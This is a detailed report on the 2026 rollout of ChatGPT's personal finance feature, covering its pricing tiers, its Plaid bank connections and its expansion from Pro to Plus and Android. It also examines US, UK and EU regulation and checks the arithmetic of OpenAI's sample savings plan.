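# The mid-2026 expansion of ChatGPT's personal finance feature beyond US Pro subscribers

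## What the finance feature does and how the May 2026 preview worked

On May 15, 2026, OpenAI began letting US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost at least $100 a month, connect their bank, card and investment accounts to ChatGPT and ask questions about their own money. OpenAI calls the feature Finances. In late June, the company extended it to US subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan and added an Android version.

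People were asking ChatGPT about money well before Finances launched. In its launch announcement, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI put their number at more than 200 million a month, counting questions about budgets, investments and future plans. The announcement does not explain how OpenAI arrived at the figure, or how many of those people live in the United States, the only country where Finances works. Before Finances, ChatGPT could answer them only from what they typed in, so someone who wanted to know where their salary went had to supply the bank statement, which Finances now fetches for them.

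### Connecting an account

The data comes through Plaid, a company that passes account data from banks and brokers to apps a customer has authorised. Many apps share Plaid's links to banks, so each app doesn't have to build its own. According to OpenAI's help article *Finances in ChatGPT*, Plaid connects to more than 12,000 financial institutions and serves over 9,000 apps and services. Quartz (2026) named Chase, Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, American Express and Capital One among the institutions available at launch.

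A user starts by opening Finances from ChatGPT's sidebar and selecting "Get started", or by typing "@Finances, connect my accounts" in any conversation. On Plaid's sign-in screens, the user picks an institution, logs in, completes any security step the bank requires, such as entering a one-time code, and chooses which accounts to connect. ChatGPT then starts syncing the data and sorts the transactions into categories such as groceries or dining. OpenAI says this usually takes a few minutes and in rare cases several hours.

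From then on the accounts sync automatically. The Finances page shows when they last synced and flags any connection that needs attention, for instance after a password change. If a bank's systems are down, the page may still show data from the last successful sync, so it is worth checking the "last synced" time before relying on a balance.

The user then sees a dashboard. At launch it covered spending, bills, subscriptions, upcoming payments, net worth and investments. By November 2026 the help article described widgets that users could reorder or hide, including spending by category, a comparison of the current month with recent trends, and how a portfolio is split between stocks, bonds, funds, cash and crypto. A widget appears only when the connected accounts supply enough data. The November version also has a credit score from the credit bureau Experian, which OpenAI added in September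 and did not offer in the preview.

Users can ask questions from the Finances page or in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's suggested questions range from simple lookups, such as which subscriptions a user is paying for or whether there are duplicate payments, to planning, such as how to pay down a credit card. ChatGPT may cite the account data behind an answer, which helps the user check it. Robinson (2026), Plaid's chief technology officer, wrote in *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance* that the benefit is answers that draw on a person's actual accounts and cash flow.

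Users can tell ChatGPT about things their bank data will not show, such as a debt to their parents, rent split with a partner, or a plan to buy a car next year. ChatGPT can save these details as financial memories for later conversations about money. Users can also tell it about a house, a private loan, or an account at a bank that Plaid does not support.

In its announcement, OpenAI showed how ChatGPT would answer a request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months, with and without account data. Without the data, ChatGPT gave common budgeting advice, suggesting fewer takeaways, fewer subscriptions and an automatic transfer on payday. With Finances connected, it used spending from February 1 to May 9, which came to about $1,620 on dining, $1,250 on shopping and $1,450 on transportation. It proposed monthly caps of $450, $300 and $400 for those categories.

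The second answer is far more specific, but its arithmetic is wrong. Over those 14 weeks, the three categories averaged roughly $500, $390 and $450 a month, so keeping to the caps would save about $190 a month. ChatGPT's plan put the savings at $550. It also recommended automatically moving $500 a month into savings, which could well leave a user short of money. This is a single example, though OpenAI picked it to show off the feature.

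### What ChatGPT can read, and what it cannot do

Finances gives ChatGPT read-only access to account data. ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and liabilities (debts such as card balances and mortgages), but not full account numbers. It cannot move money, trade or change the account.

According to the help article, ChatGPT cannot pay bills, change account settings or retirement contributions, open or close accounts, or file taxes. A user can ask when a card payment is due and whether there is enough in checking to cover it, but then has to make the payment through the bank. A bad answer therefore cannot empty an account unless someone acts on it. Even read-only access is revealing, however, because a transaction history shows where a person shops, travels and sees a doctor.

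OpenAI also says that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to act in a client's interest), a registered investment adviser, a broker-dealer, a tax preparer or a law firm. Users remain responsible for their decisions, and OpenAI tells them to consult a professional before making any with legal, tax or investment consequences. In practice, the line between ChatGPT's help and professional advice is fine, because people also take some of OpenAI's suggested questions to advisers, such as how much cash to keep in checking and what to understand about their credit before applying for a mortgage.

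How much ChatGPT can read also depends on the bank. Some institutions share balances but not a full transaction history, or leave out investment holdings, interest rates or due dates. OpenAI warns that a spending total may be wrong if it includes transfers, reimbursements, pending transactions that appear twice, or credit card payments. For example, if a user buys $80 of groceries on a card and later pays the card bill from checking, counting both transactions gives $160 of spending. Users can ask which transactions went into a total, reclassify any that are miscategorized, and have ChatGPT remember the correction.

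### Plans, prices and "Pro Lite"

In mid-2026 OpenAI offered individuals four ChatGPT plans, one of which had two tiers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* gives the US price of Go as $8 a month, and OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* gives $20 for Plus. Free and Go carried advertising, unlike Plus and Pro.

| Plan | US price per month, mid-2026 | Finances available from |
|---|---|---|
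| Free | $0 | October 2026 |
| Go | $8 | October 2026 |
| Plus | $20 | Late June 2026 |
| Pro, lower tier | $100 | May 15, 2026 |
| Pro, higher tier | $200 | May 15, 2026 |

Pro was sold at two prices during the preview, $100 and $200 a month, and news reports of the launch differed on which they gave. Hall, in *OpenAI just released new personal finance features for ChatGPT customers*, and Quartz gave $100, while Shah (2026), in *ChatGPT personal finance feature tracks your spending and bank accounts*, gave $200. Pro was a single $200 plan until April 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company added a $100 version on April 9 and kept the $200 one. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* listed both versions on May 28, two weeks into the preview, and again in early June.

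OpenAI's own price lists probably contributed to the confusion. Its *Codex Pricing* listed Pro as "from" $100 in May. A TechCrunch story from April, reproduced in BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT finally offers 100 month Pro plan*, reported that the main pricing page no longer listed a $200 plan, although OpenAI confirmed it still sold one. Reporters could have taken the $100 figure from that page or remembered the old price of $200.

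Subscribers on both Pro tiers could use Finances. This is a safe inference, though the launch announcement refers only to "Pro users". OpenAI's help page says that the two tiers have the same core capabilities and differ mainly in usage limits, which are five times those of Plus for $100 and twenty times for $200. *Introducing New $100/month Pro Tier*, a post on OpenAI's forum, says the lower price includes "access to all Pro features". Engadget's *OpenAI has a new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan* also found the same tools and models in both. The extra $100 mostly paid for heavier use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, which is unrelated to personal finance. The lowest price for access to the preview was therefore $100 a month, five times the price of Plus.

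"Pro Lite" appears to be another name for the same $100 tier. TechRadar's *OpenAI is testing a $100-a-month version of ChatGPT* used it in February, before OpenAI had announced anything. OpenAI's July 9 release notes listed Pro, Pro Lite, Enterprise and Edu customers as the first to receive ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. OpenAI's announcement of the product that day, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), lists only Pro, Enterprise and Edu. If Pro Lite had been a separate plan below Pro, one of those two lists would be wrong. OpenAI has since adopted plainer names and now sells Pro 100, Pro 200 and, since September, Pro 500.

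### The preview of May 15

The preview was available only to Pro subscribers in the United States, on the web and on iPhones and iPads, with no Android version. OpenAI said the rollout would be gradual and that some eligible users might not see the feature right away. Pro subscribers did, however, have access to Plaid's whole network of more than 12,000 institutions from the start.

Pro subscribers also had OpenAI's strongest models of the time. By default, Finances used GPT-5.5 Thinking, which works through a problem at length before answering. That model scored 79 out of 100 on OpenAI's own personal finance test. Subscribers could switch to the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro.

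OpenAI said in its announcement that it was starting small to "learn from real-world use, improve the experience, and expand thoughtfully." It planned to add Plus subscribers next, with the goal of later making Finances available to everyone. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews personal finance features in ChatGPT Pro* (2026) took "everyone" as a hint that free accounts might eventually be included, and in October they were. The announcement doesn't include dates for these steps, the number of testers, or a standard the feature had to meet before OpenAI would widen access.

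Releasing software that reads bank accounts to one group of users at a time makes sense, because faulty connections and miscounted spending can be found while few people depend on the results. But Pro subscribers are an unusual group to learn from. OpenAI's help page describes the plan as one for people who rely on AI for "high-stakes, complex work", and they were paying at least $1,200 a year for it. They probably earn more than most ChatGPT users and notice software errors sooner. OpenAI could easily have missed problems that mainly affect people with overdrafts, irregular pay or an account at a small credit union.

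The announcement includes a comment from one early user, a psychologist and member of OpenAI's Pro tester community, who said that connecting accounts had helped them work out a realistic monthly plan to pay off a mortgage. The comment shows the sort of use OpenAI had in mind, but it is weak evidence of how the preview went because OpenAI chose it and published it on launch day.

### Hiro and the origins of Finances

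A month before the preview, OpenAI bought Hiro Finance, a small company that made a similar product. Hiro, which Ethan Bloch founded in 2023, announced the sale on April 13, 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI financial planning startup Hiro Finance* (2026), Hiro's software used a chatbot to collect a person's income, recurring expenses and investments, and turned them into a financial plan with charts. Hiro called this a "personal AI CFO" (chief financial officer) and said it had helped customers manage more than $1 billion in assets.

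OpenAI seems to have bought Hiro more for its staff than its software. The Decoder's *OpenAI acquires AI finance startup Hiro, which built a "personal AI CFO"* called the deal an acqui-hire, a purchase made for the team. Hiro stopped taking new customers and planned to close on April 20. It gave existing customers until May 13, two days before Finances appeared, to export their data before it deleted everything. Neither side disclosed the price.

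Bloch joined OpenAI along with Hiro's staff of about ten, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Hiro, an AI personal finance startup*, and OpenAI confirmed the deal. The report does not give Bloch's job title at OpenAI, and the company's announcement of Finances does not mention Bloch or Hiro, so these sources don't support describing Bloch as the head or inventor of the feature. Bloch had earlier sold Digit, another consumer finance company, to the lender Oportun for more than $200 million.

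OpenAI says Finances is not simply Hiro's product under a new name, despite the timing. A spokesperson told Engadget, for *ChatGPT will offer personalized financial advice (if you connect your bank account)*, that work on the feature began before the purchase. Quartz reported that OpenAI said Hiro's financial expertise had contributed, but did not credit the team with the whole product. That account is plausible because ten people who arrived in mid-April could have improved the feature by May 15, but could hardly have built it, connected it to Plaid and tested it.

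### What OpenAI promised from Intuit

OpenAI said at launch that support for Intuit, the maker of the tax program TurboTax and the accounting program QuickBooks, was "coming soon". According to PPC Land (2026), Plaid brings data in, while Intuit would help users act on ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI gave two examples. A user who asked about the tax on a sale of shares could get an estimate from Intuit and then book a session with a local tax expert. A user who received a credit card recommendation could see the odds of approval and apply. Both would happen inside ChatGPT. Finances would then go beyond reading and explaining financial information to steering people toward financial products. Plaid's chief executive, Zach Perret, also expected the feature to grow. He told Bloomberg that "what we launch with is not what we'll end with", according to Quartz.

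The Intuit connection had apparently not arrived by November 2026. OpenAI's help article from that month lists Plaid and Experian as the data sources for Finances and does not mention Intuit. The release notes for the feature's main additions (Plus and Android in June, credit scores in September, and free accounts in October) don't mention it either. The Experian connection overlaps slightly with the Intuit one, because lenders consider credit scores, but it does not give approval odds or submit applications. ChatGPT still cannot open an account or file a tax return.

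## The June 2026 expansion to Plus subscribers and Android

In its release notes for June 26, 2026, six weeks after the preview began, OpenAI wrote that Finances was "rolling out" on the web and iOS to US subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan, and that it was "now available on Android for Pro and Plus users". Pro subscribers had been using Finances on the web and on iPhones and iPads since May, so they gained only the Android version.

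Finances itself seems to have changed little. The June entry lists connecting accounts, viewing a dashboard and asking questions about the data, all of which were in the preview.

OpenAI's June update to its announcement is a single sentence covering only who can use Finances and on which devices. OpenAI did not say then what it had learned from the preview. It may well have fixed faulty connections or miscategorized spending during those six weeks, but it published no list of fixes, error rates or count of Pro subscribers who had connected an account. It also stopped calling the feature a preview without announcing that the preview was over.

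### The Android version

Before June, Android owners on the Pro plan could open Finances on the ChatGPT website. The expansion let them use it in the Android app, which matters most to people who check their spending on a phone.

OpenAI gave no reason for leaving Android out in May, but it often launches new features without Android support. Its health feature was available only on the web and iOS when it launched in July, and so were the extra images added to free users' answers three days before the finance preview. The Android delay therefore probably had little to do with bank data in particular.

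OpenAI does not mention the ChatGPT desktop apps for Mac and Windows in the June entry or in its November 2026 help article, which lists the web, iOS and Android. OpenAI usually names the desktop app separately when a feature works there, so subscribers on a computer will probably need to use the website.

### June 25, June 26 or June 30?

Sources give three different dates for the expansion. The update at the top of OpenAI's launch announcement is dated June 25, and the release notes give June 26. Most news outlets used June 30, the date of OpenAI's public posts about the expansion.

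The most likely explanation is that OpenAI switched the feature on gradually from about June 25 and publicized it on June 30, once most Plus subscribers had it. This is an inference, as OpenAI has not explained the dates. Software companies often turn on a new feature for a small share of accounts, watch for faults, and then add more accounts over several days. Doing so here would have given OpenAI a weekend and two working days to find problems before the announcement attracted more users.

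The two earlier notices are consistent with a gradual rollout. OpenAI described Finances as "now available" to Plus and Pro users on June 25, but as still "rolling out" to Plus subscribers on June 26, so some Plus subscribers probably did not have it on the first day. The preview had also reached Pro subscribers gradually.

On June 30, a Plus subscriber replied that the feature had appeared in their account about a week earlier. Exactly a week earlier would be June 23, two days before OpenAI's earliest date, but "about a week" could also mean June 25 or 26. Alternatively, OpenAI could have tried Finances on a few Plus accounts before announcing it. One person's recollection is weak evidence for the exact day, but it suggests that access began before June 30.

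The Chinese version of the announcement page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT 中全新的個人理財體驗* (2026), has the same June 25 date, which makes a typing error less likely. This is only weak confirmation, because OpenAI presumably translated one page from the other.

"Late June" is accurate enough for most purposes. The more precise dates to use are June 25 or 26 for the start of access and June 30 for the publicity. The preview had lasted about six weeks when Plus subscribers began to join.

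### What changed between May and June

| | May 15, 2026 | Late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Pro | Plus and Pro |
| Lowest monthly price | $100 | $20 |
| Devices | Web, iPhone and iPad | Web, iPhone, iPad and Android |
| Region | United States | United States |
| Financial institutions | More than 12,000 | More than 12,000 |
| Default model | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| Connection service | Plaid | Plaid |

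In June 2026, OpenAI extended Finances to Plus subscribers and Android, which lowered the minimum price of access. The region, the number of supported institutions, the default model and the connection service stayed the same, so someone whose bank did not work with Finances in May had no particular reason to expect that it would in June.

The evidence is weaker for some of the unchanged rows than for others. OpenAI added its June update above the original announcement and left the May details of the number of institutions, the model and the connection service in place. The help article confirms that Finances still used Plaid, with more than 12,000 institutions, in November. It does not name a model, so the June entry for the model relies on the unchanged May text. GPT-5.5 Thinking may not have remained the default for long, since OpenAI was already updating a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for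 Plus and Pro subscribers in early August.

ChatGPT's menu no longer listed "GPT-5.5 Thinking" under that name, because on June 10 OpenAI had renamed the standard version "Medium" and the extended version "High". The models stayed the same.

Plus and Pro subscribers shared the same default model, but only Pro subscribers got GPT-5.5 Pro and the "Extra High" setting, which has the model reason for longer before it answers. GPT-5.5 Pro had the best score on OpenAI's personal finance test, though the gap was small (82.5 points out of 100, against 79 for the default). These differences are unlikely to matter for looking up a subscription or adding up a month's restaurant bills. They could matter more for a question with many parts, such as whether to pay off a loan early or put the money into a retirement account.

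Plus also had lower usage limits, although OpenAI's help article on Finances does not mention a separate limit on finance questions.

### The price of access

The lowest price for access to Finances fell from $100 to $20 a month, a difference of $960 over 12 monthly payments.

OpenAI did not lower the price of either plan, and it did not charge separately for Finances. Plus is a general subscription. In its description of the plan, OpenAI lists benefits such as priority access at busy times, higher message limits and a wider choice of models. The real cost of Finances therefore depended on what a person was already paying:

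| Situation in late June 2026 | Extra monthly cost of getting Finances |
|---|---|
| Already on Plus or Pro | $0 |
| On Go, moving to Plus | $12 |
| On Free, moving to Plus | $20 |

Existing Plus subscribers benefited most because they got the feature at no extra cost. For people on the free plan, $20 a month was still a lot to pay for a budgeting tool, particularly if they had little money. The subscription made more sense for those who also wanted its other features.

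The expansion also gave some Pro subscribers a reason to downgrade. Someone who joined the $100 tier on May 15 just to try Finances would have paid again on June 15, for a total of $200 before Plus subscribers had access. Moving to Plus would let them keep Finances and save $80 a month, but they would lose GPT-5.5 Pro and the higher usage limits.

The yearly figures help compare the plans, but nobody had to pay for a full year of Plus to use Finances. OpenAI began opening the feature to free accounts on October 2. By then, a person who joined Plus on June 26 only to use Finances would have made four monthly payments, or $80 in total.

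### Who still did not have access

People on the Free and Go plans in the United States had to wait until October. The expansion excluded subscribers in other countries, even if they paid for Plus or Pro.

Finances was also unavailable on the plans that OpenAI sells to organizations, including Business, Enterprise and Edu (the plan for universities). The June entry lists only Plus and Pro, and the November help article adds only Free and Go. OpenAI does not explain why, but connecting an employee's personal bank account to a workspace that the employer manages would be an obvious problem. An employee who wanted to use Finances would have needed a personal ChatGPT account.

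OpenAI does not give a minimum age for Finances in its release notes or help article. A month later, it limited the health feature to users who were 18 or older. This suggests that Finances had no special age limit, though a rule could also appear in OpenAI's general terms or the sign-up process. A teenager would still need a bank account with its own online login.

OpenAI did not say how many people gained access in June. Because Plus costs less than Pro, the group was probably much larger than the Pro subscribers who had the preview. But many Plus subscribers pay for help with writing or coding and may not want to connect a bank account to Finances.

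### How the press reported it

In *OpenAI's personal finance features for ChatGPT expands to more customers*, Hall (2026) correctly reported on June 30 that Finances had expanded from the $100 plan to the $20 plan and was available in the United States. Hall did not mention Android, so Pro subscribers with Android phones would not have learned from the article that the expansion affected them.

Hall added the note to the top of the May article instead of writing a new one. The older text below it still describes Finances as "rolling out starting today for some subscribers" and says that OpenAI is limiting the release for now. Both statements were true on May 15. The original 9to5Mac version also said that Plus did not yet support the feature, which stopped being true in June. Plan and price details in May articles about Finances, or in quotations from them, may be out of date, so it helps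 to check the date before relying on them.

The starting date is the detail that most often needs correcting. In *ChatGPT擴展理財功能了！可連結金融帳戶 月費及限制地區一次看*, published by the Taiwanese news site NOWnews on July 1, 顏 (2026) reported that OpenAI was opening Finances to Plus users "from June 30". The article was right that only Pro subscribers had been able to use it before, but June 30 was the day OpenAI publicized the expansion. OpenAI's own pages had already been describing Plus access for several days. A reporter working from the June 30 posts had little reason to look for an earlier date.

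At least one reporter tried the feature. Schwartz (2026) published a first-hand test, *I let ChatGPT look at my bank account and survived*, on July 1.

### Early requests and the Apple Card

Users' early requests included support for Apple Card, Apple's credit card. The request was reasonable, since a budgeting tool is much less useful if it leaves out the card a person uses every day. However, a few replies to a company's posts do not show how common the problem was, because people whose accounts connected without trouble had less reason to write.

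OpenAI's help article does not mention Apple Card, but it gives general advice for anyone who cannot find a bank or card issuer. OpenAI says Plaid may not support the institution, may support it without supplying the data that Finances needs, or may be temporarily unable to connect reliably. It suggests checking whether the institution appears under another name, which is sensible for a card branded by one company and issued by another company's bank. If the institution still does not appear, the user can describe the account to ChatGPT, which can save the details as a financial memory.

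This workaround is enough for some questions. If a user says they owe $900 on an unsupported card, ChatGPT can include the debt in a repayment plan. But the user has to keep the figure up to date, and ChatGPT can't tell from a balance what they bought.

A missing card can also distort the spending totals. Suppose someone puts $600 of purchases on a card that isn't connected to Finances and pays the bill from a connected checking account. ChatGPT has a record of only the $600 payment. If it counts the payment as spending, the total is right but can't be split into categories such as groceries and clothes. If it ignores the payment, as it should when the card is connected, $600 of spending is missing from the budget. The user can ask ChatGPT to count these payments and remember the correction, but to get the categories right, they would have to supply the card statement.

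The credit report connection that OpenAI added in September helps a little with tracking debt. If the card's issuer reports to Experian, ChatGPT can access the balance, credit limit and payment history without a Plaid connection. The report updates only once a month and does not list individual purchases, so it cannot supply the purchases missing from a spending breakdown.

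## Why access stayed limited to the United States

The June expansion added a subscription plan and a device, but the feature remained limited to the United States. On June 30, Ethan Bloch, whose company, Hiro, was bought by OpenAI in April, gave two reasons for the limit: financial rules differ by country, and so does the access that banks give to customers' data.

Regulation is probably the bigger obstacle in the UK and the EU, because people there have a stronger legal right to share their bank data than Americans do.

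### Where information ends and advice begins

Anyone in the US or the UK can explain how an index fund works, but a company may need a regulator's permission to tell people what to do with their money. The two countries have different rules about when guidance requires that permission.

The main US federal law on investment advice is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities, such as shares, bonds and funds, for compensation. Most questions to Finances, such as those about a grocery budget, fall outside the Act because they don't concern securities. Questions about a portfolio are more likely to be covered. The Act exempts genuine newspapers and financial publications, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters that gave every reader the same investment advice. OpenAI would have trouble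 relying on this exemption for Finances because the answers depend on what each user owns.

In the UK, a company generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to advise an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, for example by telling them to sell their Tesco shares. The rule doesn't usually cover general remarks about types of investment, such as a suggestion to hold more shares and fewer bonds.

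The UK also regulates debt counselling, which includes advising a borrower on how to pay off a debt under a credit agreement. This could be a problem for OpenAI, which suggests that users ask Finances for a practical plan to pay down their credit card debt. The US Investment Advisers Act does not cover that kind of advice. In the UK, explaining that clearing the most expensive debt first usually saves money is general information, but telling a particular person to put their spare £200 a month toward one card and pay the minimum on another is much closer to debt counselling.

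British users can already describe their debts to ChatGPT and ask the same thing, so this problem already exists. But Finances would make personal answers routine, and OpenAI would find it harder to argue that ChatGPT was only giving general information.

OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is neither a fiduciary nor a registered investment adviser, warning them not to expect the fiduciary duty that registered advisers in the US owe their clients. But whether a company needs to register depends on what it does, whatever its disclaimers say. The disclaimers also use US legal categories, "registered investment adviser" and "broker-dealer", and replacing these with British terms would not be enough for a British version if ChatGPT's answers amounted to regulated advice.

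The UK relaxed its rules somewhat in April 2026, when the FCA began allowing "targeted support". Authorised firms can now suggest a product or course of action to a group of people in similar circumstances without giving full individual advice. That might suit a chatbot, but OpenAI would need authorisation or an authorised partner.

EU law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about financial instruments, and a firm authorised to give it in one member state can usually offer it in the others. Rules on debt advice vary more between countries. OpenAI could therefore have to adjust ChatGPT's answers for individual countries even after dealing with the EU-wide rules.

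### Who has a right to share bank data

For ordinary bank accounts, the law requires American banks to share less than banks elsewhere, though Bloch's second reason could suggest the opposite.

Section 1033 of the US Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalized a rule to implement that right. The rule would have required banks to share data with companies their customers authorised, without charging those companies, and it set a compliance deadline of April 1, 2026 for the largest data providers.

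That deadline passed without effect. Banking groups had sued on the day the CFPB finalized the rule, and on October 29, 2025, a federal court in Kentucky delayed the compliance dates until the CFPB finished reconsidering it. According to Orrick's *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule* (2025), the court found that the banks were likely to win several of their claims. The rule remains in the federal code, but the CFPB cannot enforce it.

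The CFPB has since drafted a replacement, which it sent to the White House for review in early August 2026 (Berry, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*, 2026). The proposal was still under review in October, according to Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026). After the White House clears it, the CFPB has to publish it and take public comments, typically for 60 days, before it can adopt a final version.

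The most disputed question is whether banks may charge for the data. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center of Section* cites a June report by the law firm Ballard Spahr that the CFPB was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests. Such fees could matter a great deal for Finances, which syncs accounts automatically and so requests data even when the user isn't asking anything. In the summer of 2025, JPMorgan Chase sent proposed fees to Plaid and other companies that collect bank data, as Columbia Gorge News reported.

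State law could eventually fill part of the gap. Two companion bills in New York would ban such fees and set penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Bloom Credit reported that both were still in committee.

OpenAI therefore launched Finances six weeks after the first deadline of a rule that nobody could enforce. It could do so because Plaid had spent more than a decade building connections to American banks, and many banks have their own reasons to cooperate. Banks dislike screen scraping, in which some data companies without an official connection log in with the customer's password and copy what appears on the page. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* describes banks building dedicated connections for outside companies while trying to stop the scraping. Wells Fargo and PNC, for instance, told the data company Trustly to stop scraping their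 customers' accounts.

By contrast, UK and EU laws have required banks since January 2018 to give regulated companies access to a customer's payment accounts if the customer agrees. The UK's competition authority also made the nine largest banks build a common way for those companies to connect.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable duty on banks to share data with outside companies | No federal duty | Yes | Yes |
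| Who can collect the data | Companies that reach terms with the banks, or use a service such as Plaid | Companies with FCA registration or authorisation | Companies with a national regulator's approval |
| Can banks charge for basic access? | Yes, while the court order stands | No | No |
| Accounts the duty covers | None | Payment accounts, including most credit cards | Payment accounts |

The last row helps explain why OpenAI might still find the US easier. The UK and EU duties cover payment accounts, which people use for everyday transactions, such as current accounts (checking accounts in the US). They do not cover share portfolios, pensions or mortgages. US banks and brokers voluntarily share data on many of these through Plaid, which is how Finances can show a user's investments and net worth. A British version that relied only on the UK duty could track spending and subscriptions well,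 but it would leave out much of what people own and owe.

Plaid operates in Canada, the UK and much of the EU as well as the US, so OpenAI would not need a new supplier there. In the UK, Plaid has FCA authorisation, which OpenAI might be able to rely on to collect the data, but this would not give it permission to offer investment or debt advice. India and Brazil have national data-sharing systems, but Plaid has not traditionally served either country, so OpenAI would probably need a local partner in both.

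Bloch's point about data is therefore strongest for countries where Plaid doesn't operate and for accounts other than everyday bank accounts. It is a much weaker explanation for why a British subscriber could not connect a current account in June.

### Experian's app in the UK

British users could already reach some financial services through ChatGPT, because outside companies can build apps that run inside it. MoneySuperMarket, a price comparison site, launched one in February 2026 (Sulaiman, 2026, *MoneySuperMarket launches ChatGPT app*). Experian followed in March with an app that let people compare credit scores by postcode. It used the company's aggregated, anonymised data and could not show users their own scores.

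On August 20, Experian added personal credit scores. A user tags @Experian in a conversation and signs in to their Experian account. A small panel that Experian controls then shows their score, how it has changed and what went into it. The app can also compare current account offers in a table. Scores run from 0 to 1,250, a range that Experian recently extended from 0–999, according to Flanagan in *New Experian credit score shake-up*.

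The score appears in a widget in the conversation, but Experian says it designed the app so that the model behind ChatGPT does not receive the score or use it to generate responses. If a user asks whether their score is good enough for a mortgage, ChatGPT can only answer in general terms unless they type the number in. Experian sends people to its own app or website for a full credit report and tips on improving their score.

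In Finances, by contrast, the model answers from the user's data, which in the US credit-score feature includes data from Experian itself. Technology therefore doesn't seem to be the reason the model lacks access to British scores.

Experian says the separation is for security and privacy, and does not mention the rules on advice. The design probably helps with those rules too, because ChatGPT cannot base a recommendation on a score it doesn't have. Experian also keeps control of the sign-in and what the widget displays. Hosting an app like this is a much smaller commitment for OpenAI than collecting the data and answering questions about it.

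According to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT users in the UK gain their 1250 Experian credit score*, Experian has not published a technical specification of how the separation works or named an outside auditor. The public therefore has to rely on the company's own account of it.

Experian's launch shows that ChatGPT can display a British user's personal financial data. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI could offer Finances in the UK unchanged, because Experian's app skips the step that makes Finances useful.

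It also reveals little about demand. In Experian's survey of 691 British adults with the ChatGPT app, 86% said they would trust an Experian app in ChatGPT. Rijo points out that these people already used ChatGPT and were judging a product that did not yet exist. They were also judging a credit bureau that already holds their records, and might feel differently about giving OpenAI their bank transactions.

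### Plans for other countries

When OpenAI opened Finances to free users in the US in October, it said it was working on bringing the feature to more markets. In mid-November, its help article still listed only the United States.

The UK looks like one of the easier places to expand next, because Plaid already operates there and there is a legal right to share payment data. A first British version might well cover spending and bills but include fewer investments and give more cautious answers about debt than the American one. Canada is also plausible because Plaid already works there, although the country only passed its first open banking law in 2024.

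An early sign of a British launch could appear on the FCA's public register. A company that wants to show people information from their bank accounts generally has to register with the FCA or act as the agent of a firm that already has permission, and the register lists both.

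## How good the financial answers are

For most questions, Plus subscribers could expect answers from Finances as good as those Pro subscribers got for five or ten times the price. Both plans used the same default model, and the stronger model reserved for Pro scored only slightly higher on OpenAI's own test.

The quality of the default answers is harder to judge. OpenAI has published a benchmark score and one long sample answer, and at least one journalist has tried Finances on real accounts. Independent researchers have tested chatbots' financial advice more thoroughly, but they typed or pasted the information into the prompt instead of connecting accounts.

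### OpenAI's benchmark

More than 50 finance professionals working with OpenAI graded ChatGPT's answers to what the company calls challenging personal finance tasks. Each model's score, out of 100, combines the experts' grades for response quality with a measure of accuracy. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 79 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5, compared with 59.4 for an older model, GPT-5.3 Instant, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account*.

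GPT-5.5 Thinking scored almost 20 points higher than the older model, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored only another 3.5 points higher. Some of the 20-point gain probably comes from the extra time Thinking models spend on a problem, because OpenAI designs its Instant models to reply quickly.

A score of 79 combines quality and accuracy, so it is not the percentage of answers that were right. OpenAI has not published the two separate scores or their weights. If they counted equally, a model could reach 79 with 90 for quality and 68 for accuracy, or the reverse. In the first case, its answers would be clear and look helpful but would too often be wrong.

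OpenAI has not published the tasks either, or said how many there were, so it is unclear whether the 3.5-point gap between the two GPT-5.5 models reflects a real difference in ability. A gap that size could easily be luck on 40 tasks, but probably not on several thousand. There is also no human score for comparison, so 79 could be better or worse than a competent financial planner's score.

OpenAI also does not say whether the models worked from transaction data or from a written summary of someone's finances. With a summary, the models would not have to turn a long list of transactions into correct totals, a step where Finances can easily make mistakes.

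SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored 60% on FinanceAgent, an outside benchmark with tasks such as analyzing companies' earnings reports. Household budgeting is a different kind of work, and a model could be good at one and mediocre at the other.

### Checking the $705 savings plan

In the savings plan from OpenAI's launch announcement, ChatGPT overestimated how much a user would save by limiting spending on dining, shopping and transportation. It estimated that the full plan, which also covers groceries and subscriptions, would save about $705 a month for a user who earns $110,000 a year.

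ChatGPT's spending totals cover 98 days, or about 3.2 months. The table below compares the monthly averages with ChatGPT's limits. The averages and the savings based on them are this report's calculations, not OpenAI's.

| Category | Total, Feb 1 to May 9 | Monthly average | ChatGPT's monthly limit | Saving against the average | Saving in ChatGPT's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $1,620 | $503 | $450 | $53 | $200 |
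| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 | $88 | $200 |
| Transportation | $1,450 | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries and household | $2,150 | $668 | $543 to $652 | $16 to $124 | $125 |
| Subscriptions and bills | $420 | $130 | None | $30 | $30 |
| Total | $6,890 | $2,140 | | $237 to $345 | $705 |

For groceries, ChatGPT suggested $125 to $150 a week, which the table shows as a monthly amount. It set no limit for subscriptions, so the table uses ChatGPT's estimate of $30.

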